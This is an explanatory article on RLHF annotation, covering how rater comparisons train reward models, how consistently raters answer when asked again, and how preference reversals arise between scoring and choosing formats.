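# Letting human raters revise their judgments after reflection in AI training

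## How do raters' judgments train a model, and where could a rater change one?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models to produce outputs that people prefer. Developers pay raters (also called annotators, labellers or crowd workers) to read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Each of these judgments is called a comparison. Developers usually ask for each comparison once and keep the answer.

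A rater's immediate judgment of the responses can differ from the considered judgment they reach after more thought, with or without new information. Developers could let raters replace the immediate judgment with the considered one, ask them again later, or keep the immediate judgment. The choice matters because, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, RLHF assumes that raters' answers reflect what they genuinely prefer.

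A person taking tablets for high blood pressure asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore back. According to Reply A, which is short and friendly, a few days of ibuprofen is fine for most people, best with food. Reply B is longer and less pleasant to read. It includes a warning that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and, taken with some blood pressure medicines, strain the kidneys. It ends with advice to ask a pharmacist first. A rater comparing the two picks A.

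### From a click to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, the best-known early example of the method. About 40 contractors supplied the human data. OpenAI first fine-tuned a language model, GPT-3, on answers the contractors had written. Contractors then ranked the model's responses, and the team used those rankings to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and predicts, as a single number, how highly raters would score that response. In the last stage, the language model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to earn higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from where it had started. Raters preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT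 model to those of the original GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many parameters.

The step that turns choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for the two replies. Suppose ibuprofen reply A scores 1.5 and reply B scores 0.5. The gap is 1, so the formula gives A a 73% chance of being preferred. Equal scores would give 50%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten to both scores doesn't change it.

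Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' recorded choices more probable. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the recorded choice. The penalty is 0.31 for the recorded choice of A and would have been 1.31 for B. A label for A widens the gap between the scores with a force of 0.27 (one minus 0.73), while a label for B narrows it with a force of 0.73. Changing the click from A to B therefore removes the push toward A and adds a push toward B that is nearly three times as strong, because the reward model had predicted that the rater would choose A.

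The formula doesn't include when the rater judged, how long they thought, or whether they would have answered the same way the next day. The standard derivation in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from "a static dataset of comparisons". Raters often answer on a graded scale, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but Lambert notes in the lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data* that almost everyone reduces the grades to chosen and rejected before training. If a rater reconsiders and moves from "much better" to "slightly better", the training label therefore usually stays the same.

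In other interfaces, one revision can change several comparisons. InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine responses at once. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise comparisons, and moving the top response to the bottom reverses eight of them.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, uses the language model itself as the reward model instead of training a separate one. A response's reward is the scaled logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the model in training to its probability under the starting model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, so the developer can train the language model directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones.

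With or without a reward model, a label that changes after training has no effect until the developer uses it to train again.

### Four ways of judging twice

Suppose the rater's answer for the ibuprofen pair is now B. Four quite different histories could lie behind that.

The rater may have meant B all along, hit the wrong button, and fixed it at once. Correcting a slip like this changes the record but not the judgment, and it is hard to see a case for keeping the first click.

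In a revision, the rater deliberately changes an earlier judgment that they can see. Ten comparisons later, they scroll back, see that they marked A, reread the line about kidneys and decide that the friendlier tone had swayed them. Because they can see the old answer, some raters might stick to it to be consistent. Others might take the offer of a second look as a hint that they got it wrong.

In delayed re-rating, the developer asks the same rater the same question later and hides the first answer. Three weeks later, the ibuprofen pair reappears in a batch of new pairs, and the rater, who may not remember it, picks B this time. The rater hasn't revised the first answer, so the developer has two answers and doesn't know which one the rater considers right. The difference could reflect a changed view, a worse mood, or a toss-up between two replies that the rater finds about equally good.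 Delayed re-rating is therefore a decent way to measure how stable judgments are, but on its own it is a poor way to correct them.

A rater may also change their answer because they have learned something, such as from a pharmacist's note, a search result, or a report of what happened to someone who followed reply A. The new answer need not contradict the old one, since "which reply looks better to me?" and "which reply is better, given how these drugs interact?" are different questions. If the developer wanted the second question answered, it should arguably have supplied the note at the start.

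### What published pipelines document

The clearest published case of a built-in chance to revise covers several kinds of judgment. In *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026), 599 raters judged pairs of emails and other actions that AI agents had drafted. Raters marked whether each draft leaked private information or left out something useful, chose the better draft overall, and explained their reasons in at least 12 written words. After they submitted these judgments, they saw an AI-generated summary of what each draft contained and where the two differed. The summary did not include a verdict on privacy. Raters could then change their labels, preference or explanation before saving.

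The interface also warned raters about likely slips if they preferred the only draft they had marked as leaking or tried to save after less than 90 seconds. Raters could dismiss the warning. The designers showed the summary after the first answer so that it could correct oversights without anchoring that answer. For the ibuprofen pair, such a summary might show the rater a kidney warning they had skimmed past. Changing their judgment in response would be a revision that also drew on a little new information.

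In their description of the procedure, Tamber and colleagues don't say how often raters changed something or in which direction. They define an annotation as containing one preference, rather than separate preferences from before and after a change. Each rater could complete only one set of six items, so the design had no room for re-rating after a delay.

In other projects, someone other than the original rater usually does the second review. For *HelpSteer* (2023), a public dataset of ratings by about 200 people in the US, the vendor Scale AI put every annotation through at least two human reviews as well as automated checks. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a later dataset in the series, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected three to five independent judgments of each pair, each with a justification of 10 to 50 words. They averaged the three scores that agreed most closely, and discarded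 the pair if those three lay more than two points apart on a scale from −3 to 3. If four raters prefer reply A and a fifth prefers B, the procedure for combining scores has no step in which the fifth looks again or the other four read the fifth's reasons, even though the fifth may have noticed something the others missed. Agreement in the finished dataset is very high (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect), but Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the filtering, so it doesn't show how firmly any single rater held a view.

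InstructGPT had less protection against mistaken judgments. To save money, the team collected only one contractor's label for most comparisons, although contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. The contractors had written instructions and a shared chat room for questions, which could help them before they made a judgment but didn't let them revise it afterward.

Datasets differ in how raters may research even a first judgment. Wang and colleagues encouraged raters to check facts on the internet but forbade them to use language models. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), raters could consult search engines and leading chatbots, and the team discarded pairs that a rater could not decide. A rater who looked up ibuprofen before choosing has already done much of the reflection, so a first answer in one dataset may be closer to a considered judgment than a second answer in another.

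Little is publicly known beyond these cases. Lambert writes in the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it; the HelpSteer datasets are the largest recent releases. Commercial labs normally don't publish the detailed instructions they give their raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) surveyed the main published pipelines and found that the reasons for their design choices were often partial, implicit or missing. It is mostly not public knowledge whether raters working for large labs today can reopen a comparison they made the day before.

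The delivery schedule suggests when a rater's change could still be useful. Lambert writes that in a typical contract, the vendor delivers comparisons in weekly batches over about six weeks, and the developer expects to throw away a larger share of the early ones. Developers also want comparisons of responses from the current model or a closely related one. A rater who reconsiders a judgment the same afternoon can probably still change it before the batch is delivered. A month later, the developer may have already replaced the model that produced the responses. In production, developers repeatedly update both the preference data and the reward models, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. But in the loop that Ouyang and colleagues set out, the new data are comparisons of the newest model's responses, and old comparisons are not sent back to the people who made them.

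### What raters still do in 2026

Human comparisons are now one training signal among several. When a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, the reward can come from that check. For open-ended tasks, developers also use AI judges, which often apply a rubric (a written list of criteria) to each response. Wang and colleagues say people are still needed for work that nobody can easily verify, such as an engaging story. The ibuprofen question falls in between, because a reference book can settle the drug interaction but not whether B's caution is worth its length.

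The big developers still hire raters. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 lists their work as "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", in a passage that the policy-comparison site ConductAtlas reproduces. The card for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic published in July 2026, also has a section on crowd workers. According to Lambert, it is unknown how much of the preference data behind the latest models comes from people and how much from AI. Not every rating trains a model. In late 2024 Google told Engadget, for *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, that its raters' scores did not directly affect its algorithms and were used in aggregate to measure how well its systems worked. If a rater revised one of those scores, the revision would correct the measurement without changing the model.

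Human comparisons still matter when models are trained with rubrics. Most rubric methods take their rubrics from human annotators or from proprietary models, according to *C2* (2026). In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), a model learns to write rubrics and earns a reward when its rubric ranks the report that people preferred above the one they rejected. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) generates five candidate rubrics for each labelled pair and keeps those that support the original preference. A rater's hasty choice can therefore affect the rubrics too. If the rater chose A for its tone, a rubric with a line on drug interactions would favour B and fail the check, while a rubric that rewards brevity would pass.

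Tamber and colleagues instead use an AI judge that reads the raters' labels and written reasons for two reference drafts each time it scores a new one. After they trained a small open model with this judge, it produced drafts that neither leaked nor omitted anything in 32.6% of test cases. The figure was 26.1% when they trained the same model with a reward model that had learned only from the raters' preferences and leak labels, and 19.1% before either kind of training. The written reasons may well contain information that the click does not, but the judge was also given labels for omissions, which the reward model never learned from.

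Some recent pipelines leave raters almost nothing to revise. The judge in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) learns from the median scores of several frontier models. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), three ordinary users in effect provide a sanity check on the results.

Where human comparisons are used in training, a developer has to decide whether raters may revise a comparison after submitting it, and which judgment should count when the immediate and considered ones differ. The developer can make these decisions separately, since it could allow revisions and still train on the original judgment.

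## How often do raters answer differently when asked again?

How much revision could matter depends on how many judgments raters would change. Almost nobody has measured this for the comparisons that train AI models. Raters in the widely used datasets rarely see the same output twice, as Ghafouri and colleagues note, so researchers can't use those datasets to count how often raters contradict themselves.

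The closest measurement comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studied whether people like chatbot answers that draw on stored facts about them. Participants supplied queries from their own ChatGPT histories. For each query, they compared a response written with access to those facts and one written without it, then used a five-point scale that included "about the same" to mark which they would rather receive. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

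Raters preferred the same response both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). They did so in 34 of the 46 comparisons (73.9%) where they had originally called one response "much better", but in only 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it "slightly better", which is not far above the 50% expected by chance.

These raters were arguably more likely than most to know what they wanted, because the questions were their own and the team had picked pairs in which the memories substantially changed the response. A contractor judging a stranger's question about ibuprofen might answer less consistently. But raters should be more consistent when one response is plainly wrong than when both are competent and differ in how personal they are.

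The 75 judgments came from only ten people, and even if they were independent, sampling error alone would leave a range of roughly 57% to 77% around the 68% figure. The gap between "much" and "slightly" is also small enough to be chance, though it is in the expected direction. The 68% counts only cases where the rater preferred the same response both times, so in some of the 24 mismatches the rater may have changed to "about the same" rather than to the other response.

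Because of this result, the team built and tested its reward model only on the "much better" judgments, which left 291 of the 821 pairs.

### What noise alone would produce

One could read 68% as people changing their minds about a third of the time, but plain noise gives the same number. Suppose a rater has a settled preference on every pair and records the wrong response with probability e, independently each time. The two answers match if both are right or both are wrong:

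agreement = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e(1 − e)

With e = 0.2, this comes to 0.68. Out of 100 comparisons, the rater gets 64 right both times and 4 wrong both times. They go from right to wrong in 16 and from wrong to right in another 16. These 32 reversals happen without the rater changing their mind about anything. Both batches have 80 right answers out of 100, so a developer who replaced the old answers with the new ones would pay for a second batch without improving accuracy.

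The same formula gives an error rate of about 15% for the "much better" judgments and 29% for the "slightly better" ones, as one would expect if raters make mistakes more often when the responses are close in quality.

Quite different assumptions would also produce 68% agreement. Raters might choose at random on 64% of the pairs and never waver on the other 36%, or they might never slip but have changed their minds on 32% of the pairs. Two answers per pair can't distinguish these explanations, but a third could help. When the first two answers differ, a rater who has changed their mind should repeat the second. Under constant noise, the third answer would match the first as often as the second.

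Repeat agreement is also a poor measure of accuracy, because the calculation assumes that errors are independent, and many are not. A rater who always mistakes the friendlier reply for the better one will choose A for the ibuprofen pair every time and appear perfectly reliable.

Some of the disagreement that developers attribute to differences between raters may come from individual raters answering inconsistently. The 73% agreement rate among InstructGPT's contractors suggests that their tastes differed, but contractors with identical preferences would agree at the same rate if each mistakenly chose the response they liked less 16% of the time.

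The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* may still have room to improve, even though it predicted 72.8% of the choices it was tested on, almost the same as the 73.9% at which people matched their own "much better" judgments. If those mismatches are noise, a model that correctly predicted each person's settled preference would match about 85% of the recorded choices, because testing a model involves one noisy answer, while comparing a person's answers with each other involves two.

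AI judges also change their answers when asked again. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent judge on a benchmark of chatbot conversations, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict on all three runs only 61.3% of the time. If it was choosing between two verdicts, any two runs would have matched about 74% of the time on average.

### Answers with no preference behind them

Survey respondents also answer differently when asked again. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political questions at different times, their answers on several issues were only weakly correlated. He inferred that many of them had no stable opinion. Researchers call answers given without a stable opinion non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and the distribution of answers changes a lot when a survey adds an "I don't know" option.

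Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same thing in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses on a scale up to 100. They found 44 cases in which one person had scored the same response, from the same model to the same prompt, at least 15 points apart. The average gap was 35 points. One person saw the prompt "Hello" answered with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and scored the response 10, 50 and 100.

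They sorted the 44 cases into four types:

| Type | What lies behind the rating | Example, with the two scores | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the person answers because the task requires it | An accurate explanation of geocaching rules: 89 and 15 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A view assembled on the spot from whatever comes to mind | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
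| Measurement artifact | Inattention or confusion about the task | A reply that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | A real view, here one that has not fully settled | A chatbot agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 | 1 |

A second look would affect each type differently. It can fix an artifact, since a rater who rereads the reply will probably notice that it only repeats the question. It may help a rater with an unsettled view make up their mind. It can't help with non-attitudes, where the rater never had a preference, and Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding those ratings or giving them less weight.

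Constructed preferences are harder to handle because a rater's answer can depend on which considerations come to mind. A rater could find the Kanye West reply balanced on Monday and evasive on Thursday, and both descriptions are fair. Similarly, a rater might pick A in the ibuprofen pair when thinking about friendliness and B when thinking about safety. Asking again may bring up different considerations, but not necessarily better ones. The advice for these cases is to improve the question, for instance by asking about accuracy and tone separately or by telling raters which to put first.

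Small changes in wording can also change a constructed preference. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings from 100 people, raters scored two phrasings of essentially the same request more than 30 points apart in 16.7% of cases.

The classification is weaker than the table suggests. Nobody asked the raters what they had been thinking. The coders relied on the content, including whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it, and they assumed nobody could have one about greetings. That made it almost automatic that all 18 contradictions on greetings, thanks and similar exchanges would be classified as non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that different researchers might sort borderline cases differently, and that an absent preference and a very unstable one can produce the same scores.

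They also examined only contradictions, so 25 of 44 is the share of non-attitudes among large contradictions and doesn't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. The paper gives a broader figure for PRISM, 136 contradictions among 683 similar pairs (19.9%), but that doesn't measure how often raters answer differently when asked again either. Only 65 of the 136 remained when the team required both the prompts and the responses to be identical. In most of the others, the person had scored two different responses to the same question, so the differing scores weren't contradictory.

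When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They measured inconsistency by how much each person's ratings varied across prompts on the same theme, such as privacy or self-harm, compared with random sets of prompts of the same size. Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so this doesn't measure whether raters change their answers when asked again. A person who considers one privacy question harmless and another dangerous would count as inconsistent, even if they would give the same ratings next week.

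On this measure, the more consistent half of the raters judged content 13.2 points more harmful on average. The team also simulated panels of five raters. Panels from the more consistent half reversed the verdict of panels drawn from everyone on 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half reversed it on 11. This is a good reason to care about who does the rating, but it doesn't measure how many verdicts would flip if the same people answered again. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering raters this way would make a better reward model.

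### Ten sessions and a "go back" button

The most thorough repeated-question study is *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), which asked people recruited online which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Each patient had a short list of features, such as years of life the transplant would add, time on the waiting list and number of dependents. Participants judged 60 pairs per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the pairs appeared repeatedly. The team shuffled the patients' positions and the order of the features to make repeats harder to recognise.

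The format is close to an RLHF comparison, but the material is much simpler, since a participant could take in a pair and answer in under ten seconds. The team analysed answers from 19 people in its first study and 52 in its second, after excluding anyone who answered fewer than half of the questions. The remaining participants may well have been more conscientious than those excluded.

On easy pairs, where nearly everyone chose the same patient, people were also at least 99% consistent with themselves. On controversial pairs, Boerstler and colleagues found that people changed their answers around 10–18% of the time on average. In the larger study, the rate was between 12% and 14% for each of the three controversial pairs. For any given controversial pair, between 15 and 23 people gave the same answer every time, while a few split their answers evenly between the two patients. Only five of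 the 52 people gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

These percentages measure how often a person departed from their own most frequent choice, while the 68% for AI responses measures how often two answers matched, so they aren't directly comparable. Given how much people varied, a 12–14% departure rate works out to about 80% agreement between any two of a person's answers. That is noticeably higher than 68%, but one of the two groups had only ten people, so the difference could easily shrink with a larger sample.

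On each controversial pair, people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice (a median of 8 seconds, against 6), so the inconsistency was not mainly due to rushing. The team also estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature and used the weights to score both patients. Answers were less stable when the two scores were closer. This fits indifference or a hard trade-off better than carelessness. The instability is a problem for anyone fitting a model, because close calls also reveal the most about where a person's preference switches from one patient to the other.

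The larger study added a confirmation step, which many annotation tools have in some form. After each choice, a window showed which patient was about to receive the kidney, with buttons to continue or go back. People went back to change their answer in under 2% of trials, even on the controversial pairs. The 12–14% of departures remained after everyone had been given this chance.

A likely explanation is that the window appeared while people still had the reasons for their choice in mind. Someone who had just picked a patient because of her two elderly dependents was still thinking about the dependents. Three days later, they might notice the waiting list first. Confirming 60 choices a session can also become a reflex, so some people may have clicked "continue" without reconsidering.

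If a pipeline offers only an undo button, the button will usefully catch misclicks but leave most of the instability in place. How often raters use it is also a poor measure of quality. If they undo 1% of their comparisons, they might still judge a good number of the other 99% differently the following week, and only delayed re-rating would show how many.

Unstable answers also affect the models trained on them. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each person's answers from each session, then compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person from different sessions agreed on about 80% of pairs. Some of the disagreement arose because each model had few answers to learn from, so the team repeated the procedure with simulated participants who always followed a fixed rule. Their models agreed on about 88% of pairs, which suggests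 that human inconsistency added roughly eight percentage points of disagreement.

Models of different people agreed on 73–75% of pairs, only slightly less often than two models of the same person. This comparison probably makes people look less consistent than they are, because the team trained the models used to compare different people on all of each participant's sessions. Those models had up to ten times as much data, so they were less noisy.

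The stability score also ignores the order of a person's answers. Someone who chose patient A throughout the first week and patient B throughout the second would score 50%, and so would someone who alternated every day. The first person has changed their mind and the second is undecided, so a developer would want to treat their answers differently.

### Changes that have a direction

If repeated answers differed only through noise, the changes would cancel out. A few recent studies of text annotation suggest that they don't always.

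The largest of these studies, *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026), had 25 people label techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in AI-generated dialogues. Each person labelled 30 texts, worked through about 174 others over two weeks, and then labelled the original 30 again from scratch. On average, they kept 65% of their labels for each technique. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement with their own earlier labels was 0.442. This was low, though higher than their agreement with each other (about 0.32).

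The total number of labels barely changed, from 1,821 to 1,816, but raters used the vague category "liking" 25% less and the more specific "labeling" 46% more. The most common change was from "liking" to "labeling", which looks like learning. The psychologists and communication experts were more consistent than the parents, teachers and adolescents (0.514 against 0.394), and they also added more detail the second time.

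Models that learned from the later labels also did slightly better. With 30 examples to learn from, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.536 using the later labels and 0.521 using the earlier ones. The score measured overlap with labels that the same annotators had given in the main round. The later labels may have fitted better because the annotators had developed shared habits by then, whether or not those habits were right. Without an independent answer key, the study can't fully distinguish improved skill from habit.

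A similar problem affects *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), in which two annotators scored 250 texts a second time for how subjective they were. Each annotator's new scores correlated only moderately with their old ones, yet the two annotators now agreed well with each other (a correlation of 0.678). Both may have moved towards a better reading, but some convergence would have happened anyway, because the set deliberately included texts on which they had disagreed sharply, and extreme scores tend to be less extreme the second time.

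One rater's answers can also change in a regular way. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) compared an expert's readings of three Sumerian myths from sessions months apart. The expert divided the texts in much the same places each time but gave the segments different labels. The sequence of labels was also much the same, but it started one step earlier or later. A formula that treats every change as an independent error would not capture this pattern.

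How much people change also depends on what they have to judge. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), eight people rated how similar two AI responses were rather than which was better. Each saw three pairs again later in the same session, with the responses in reverse order. On a five-point scale, they repeated their exact score in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity and 19 of 24 for similarity of meaning, and never moved by more than one point. They may have remembered some of the pairs, but it also seems easier to describe two responses consistently than to rank them. Even so, the single annotator in *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree* (2026), who scored pairs of texts for demographic disparity, gave eight hidden repeats exactly the same score only 54.2% of the time. The two scores were within one point 86.1% of the time.

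None of these tasks is exactly what RLHF raters do, and most involve only a handful of people. A developer with a working pipeline could get a better estimate cheaply. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest making 5–8% of each rater's items hidden repeats, placed at least 20 items after the original and preferably in a different session. In their example, five raters judge 2,000 items each at 50 cents an item, so repeating 5% of the items adds 500 judgments and $250 to a $5,000 budget. If the true agreement rate were 68%, those 500 repeats would measure it to within about four percentage points, compared with about ten for the 75 judgments in the memory study.

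## Why does a preference reverse when the question or the rater's standard shifts?

Hidden repeats measure how consistently raters answer the same question. But the question can change, for instance when a developer asks for a score for each response instead of a choice between two. The rater's standard can also change, as the first few hundred responses teach them what good and bad ones look like. Either change can reverse a careful rater's preference, but only a change in the rater's standard is a good reason to reopen old labels.

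### Two bets that people rank both ways

A preference reversal is a switch in which option a person favours when the way of asking changes but the options do not. For the classic demonstration, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed students pairs of bets like this one:

- Safe bet: a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
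- Long shot: a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

On average the bets are worth almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. In the first experiment, 173 students chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the safe bet about half the time, yet in 83% of those cases they put a higher price on the long shot. When they had chosen the long shot, they priced the safe bet higher only 6% of the time.

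Noise can't explain these reversals. Lichtenstein and Slovic tried a version of the error model used above for repeated comparisons, with different error rates for choices and prices, and solved for p, the probability that a person truly prefers the safe bet. In the three experiments, p(1 − p) came out between roughly 0.27 and 0.32, but it can't exceed 0.25 for any probability p.

The students weren't indifferent between the two bets either. They rated how strongly they preferred the safe bet on a four-point scale, averaging 3.10 when they later priced the long shot higher and 3.06 when they didn't. In the memory study, by contrast, raters were less consistent about their "slightly better" judgments.

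The third experiment included something close to a chance to revise. Fourteen students, playing for real money, made every choice and set every price three times. Before the third answer, the experimenter reminded them of the first two and urged them to reconsider. Even in these final answers, they priced the long shot higher in 56% of the cases where they had chosen the safe bet. In a transcript that Lichtenstein and Slovic made available, one student chose the safe bet all three times and priced it at 400 points each time, but priced the long shot at 500, 650 and 550.

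Reconsidering each question separately left most of the conflict in place. A "revise" button in a rating interface would probably have the same limitation, since the rater would still be judging by comparison.

Noise seems to play some part. In *Preference Reversals*, Alós-Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2015) found that people took longer over choices that they later contradicted when they priced the options. The researchers attribute the pattern to imprecise preferences combined with a tendency to overprice bets that offer a small chance of a large prize.

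### Preferences made while answering

Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people use different methods to price bets and to choose between them. When pricing a bet, people start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward for the risk, usually by too little. The long shot gets a high price because its starting point is $16. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, so the odds count for more. One student said that looking at the odds when choosing and at the payoffs when pricing had produced "two different perspectives on the problem".

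Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman also found, in *The causes of preference reversal*, that overpricing of long shots was the main cause of reversals. They attributed the overpricing to scale compatibility, the tendency to give more weight to a feature measured in the same units as the answer, so a question about dollars makes people focus on the dollar prizes. Slovic's 1995 review of this research, *The Construction of Preference*, reports that the reversal rate fell from 41% to 24% when experimenters replaced the cash prizes with things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners.

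Choosing biases people towards the option that is better on the most important feature, partly because that choice is easy to justify. Slovic describes a problem about two highway safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When asked to choose, 67% of people picked that programme. Other people saw the same problem with one number missing and filled it in so that the programmes would be equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives.

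Slovic argues that for complex or unfamiliar options, people often have no finished preference for any method to reveal, only the constructed kind that Ghafouri and colleagues describe. He quotes a proposal that people who design surveys on the value of the environment should work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects". On this view, the developer who writes the rating question helps shape the preference that raters express.

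Preferences that people form while making a decision may not last long. Simon (2008) found that shifts in people's preferences during a decision had disappeared after a week, and in a second experiment within 15 minutes. A rater who comes to prefer reply A while deciding may therefore be open to reply B again a few hours later, even without learning anything new.

### Judged together and judged alone

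In the experiment with the bets, students chose between bets side by side but priced them one at a time, so both the task and the presentation changed. The presentation matters on its own. In *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?*, people who evaluated gambles separately favoured the riskier ones whether they were choosing or pricing.

In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked all the students the same question, how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary, and changed only whether they saw one dictionary or two. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary, while those who saw only one tended to offer more if it was the intact one.

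According to Hsee, the preference reverses because some features are hard to evaluate in isolation. Most students don't know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. When students see both dictionaries together, they can judge the number of entries by comparison.

In a second experiment, reported in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999), students offered salaries to two job candidates. One had written 70 programs in a specialised language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had a 4.9 average. When students judged the candidates together, they offered the experienced one an average of $33,200 and the other $31,200. When they judged each candidate alone, they offered the experienced one $26,800 and the one with better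 grades $32,700. The students had said they understood the grades but had much less idea how to interpret the number of programs.

An omission is among the hardest features of an AI response to evaluate when a rater sees only that response. A rater who sees only the friendly ibuprofen reply can judge its tone at a glance, but can't tell that a kidney warning is missing unless they already know about the interaction. Seeing the longer reply next to it shows them the warning, although the rater in the example still chose the friendly one.

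In that case the side-by-side judgment looks better informed. It was also clearly better in an experiment by Hsee (1998), where people judging the sets separately valued 24 intact dishes above a set with the same 24, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. But a comparison draws attention to any difference, including ones that shouldn't matter.

### Scores and comparisons of AI responses

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) reports an early test on AI feedback. People scored responses from Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot model of the time, from 1 to 7, and separately compared them in pairs. In almost 60% of 500 pairs, the scores and the comparisons disagreed about which response was better.

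Most of the disagreement between the two formats comes from ties. In 45% of the pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, while the two produced opposite winners in only 14%. But both formats produced a winner in fewer than half of the pairs, and in about a third of those, the winners differed.

It is hard to tell how much of this comes from the change of format. The pairs with conflicting verdicts were closer in quality, as would be expected if the conflicts were noise, whereas the reversals over bets were strongly held. Bansal and colleagues also collected the two kinds of feedback independently, so some of the conflict may be disagreement between people. In one of their examples, annotators who compared two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while those who scored the responses marked the dense one down for its density.

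The evaluation format also affected which training method appeared to work better. The team trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, both supplied by GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people judged the results by comparison, the model trained on comparisons improved the win rate against a reference model by 11.2 percentage points, and the one trained on scores improved it by 5.3. When people judged by scores, the gains were 4.3 points for the model trained on comparisons and 5 for the one trained on scores. This difference is too small to mean much, but the large advantage of training on comparisons had disappeared.

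Newer data look much more consistent. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), raters read two responses, scored each from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and other qualities, and then said which was better and by how much. The gap between the helpfulness scores correlated at 0.90 with the final preference. This is nearly the opposite of the Alpaca result, and the procedure probably explains a good part of the difference. Raters scored the two responses side by side and stated their preference straight afterwards. The team also filtered the judgments for agreement, much as it later did for HelpSteer3-Preference, which removed 10% of the pairs.

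When two responses had the same helpfulness score, the raters' combined judgment still favoured one of them 45.5% of the time. Some of these preferences probably reflect real differences that a five-point scale is too coarse to capture, and others are probably guesses that raters had to make because the comparison had no option for a tie. Neither format was clearly better for training reward models. On a standard benchmark, the best model trained only on scores reached 93.0 and the best trained only on comparisons reached 92.7. Training on helpfulness scores first and then on comparisons produced a score of 93.7.

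*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) reports the cleanest test, because the same people judged the same material in two ways at different times. Thirty-three annotators from a graduate computer science course worked through 720 pairs of responses from an Anthropic dataset. In one task they scored each response separately from 1 to 5, and in the other they chose between the two or said they had no preference. The team reshuffled the items between tasks.

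An annotator's scores and choices gave the same verdict for 60% of pairs, counting "no preference" as a verdict, and opposite winners for 12%. Among pairs where both tasks produced a winner, the rate of opposite winners works out to between 17% and 23%, noticeably lower than in the Alpaca data.

The 60% is striking next to the agreement between different people. Two annotators doing the same task agreed on 54% of pairs when scoring and 59% when choosing. By this measure, asking the same person in another format changed the answers about as much as asking someone else.

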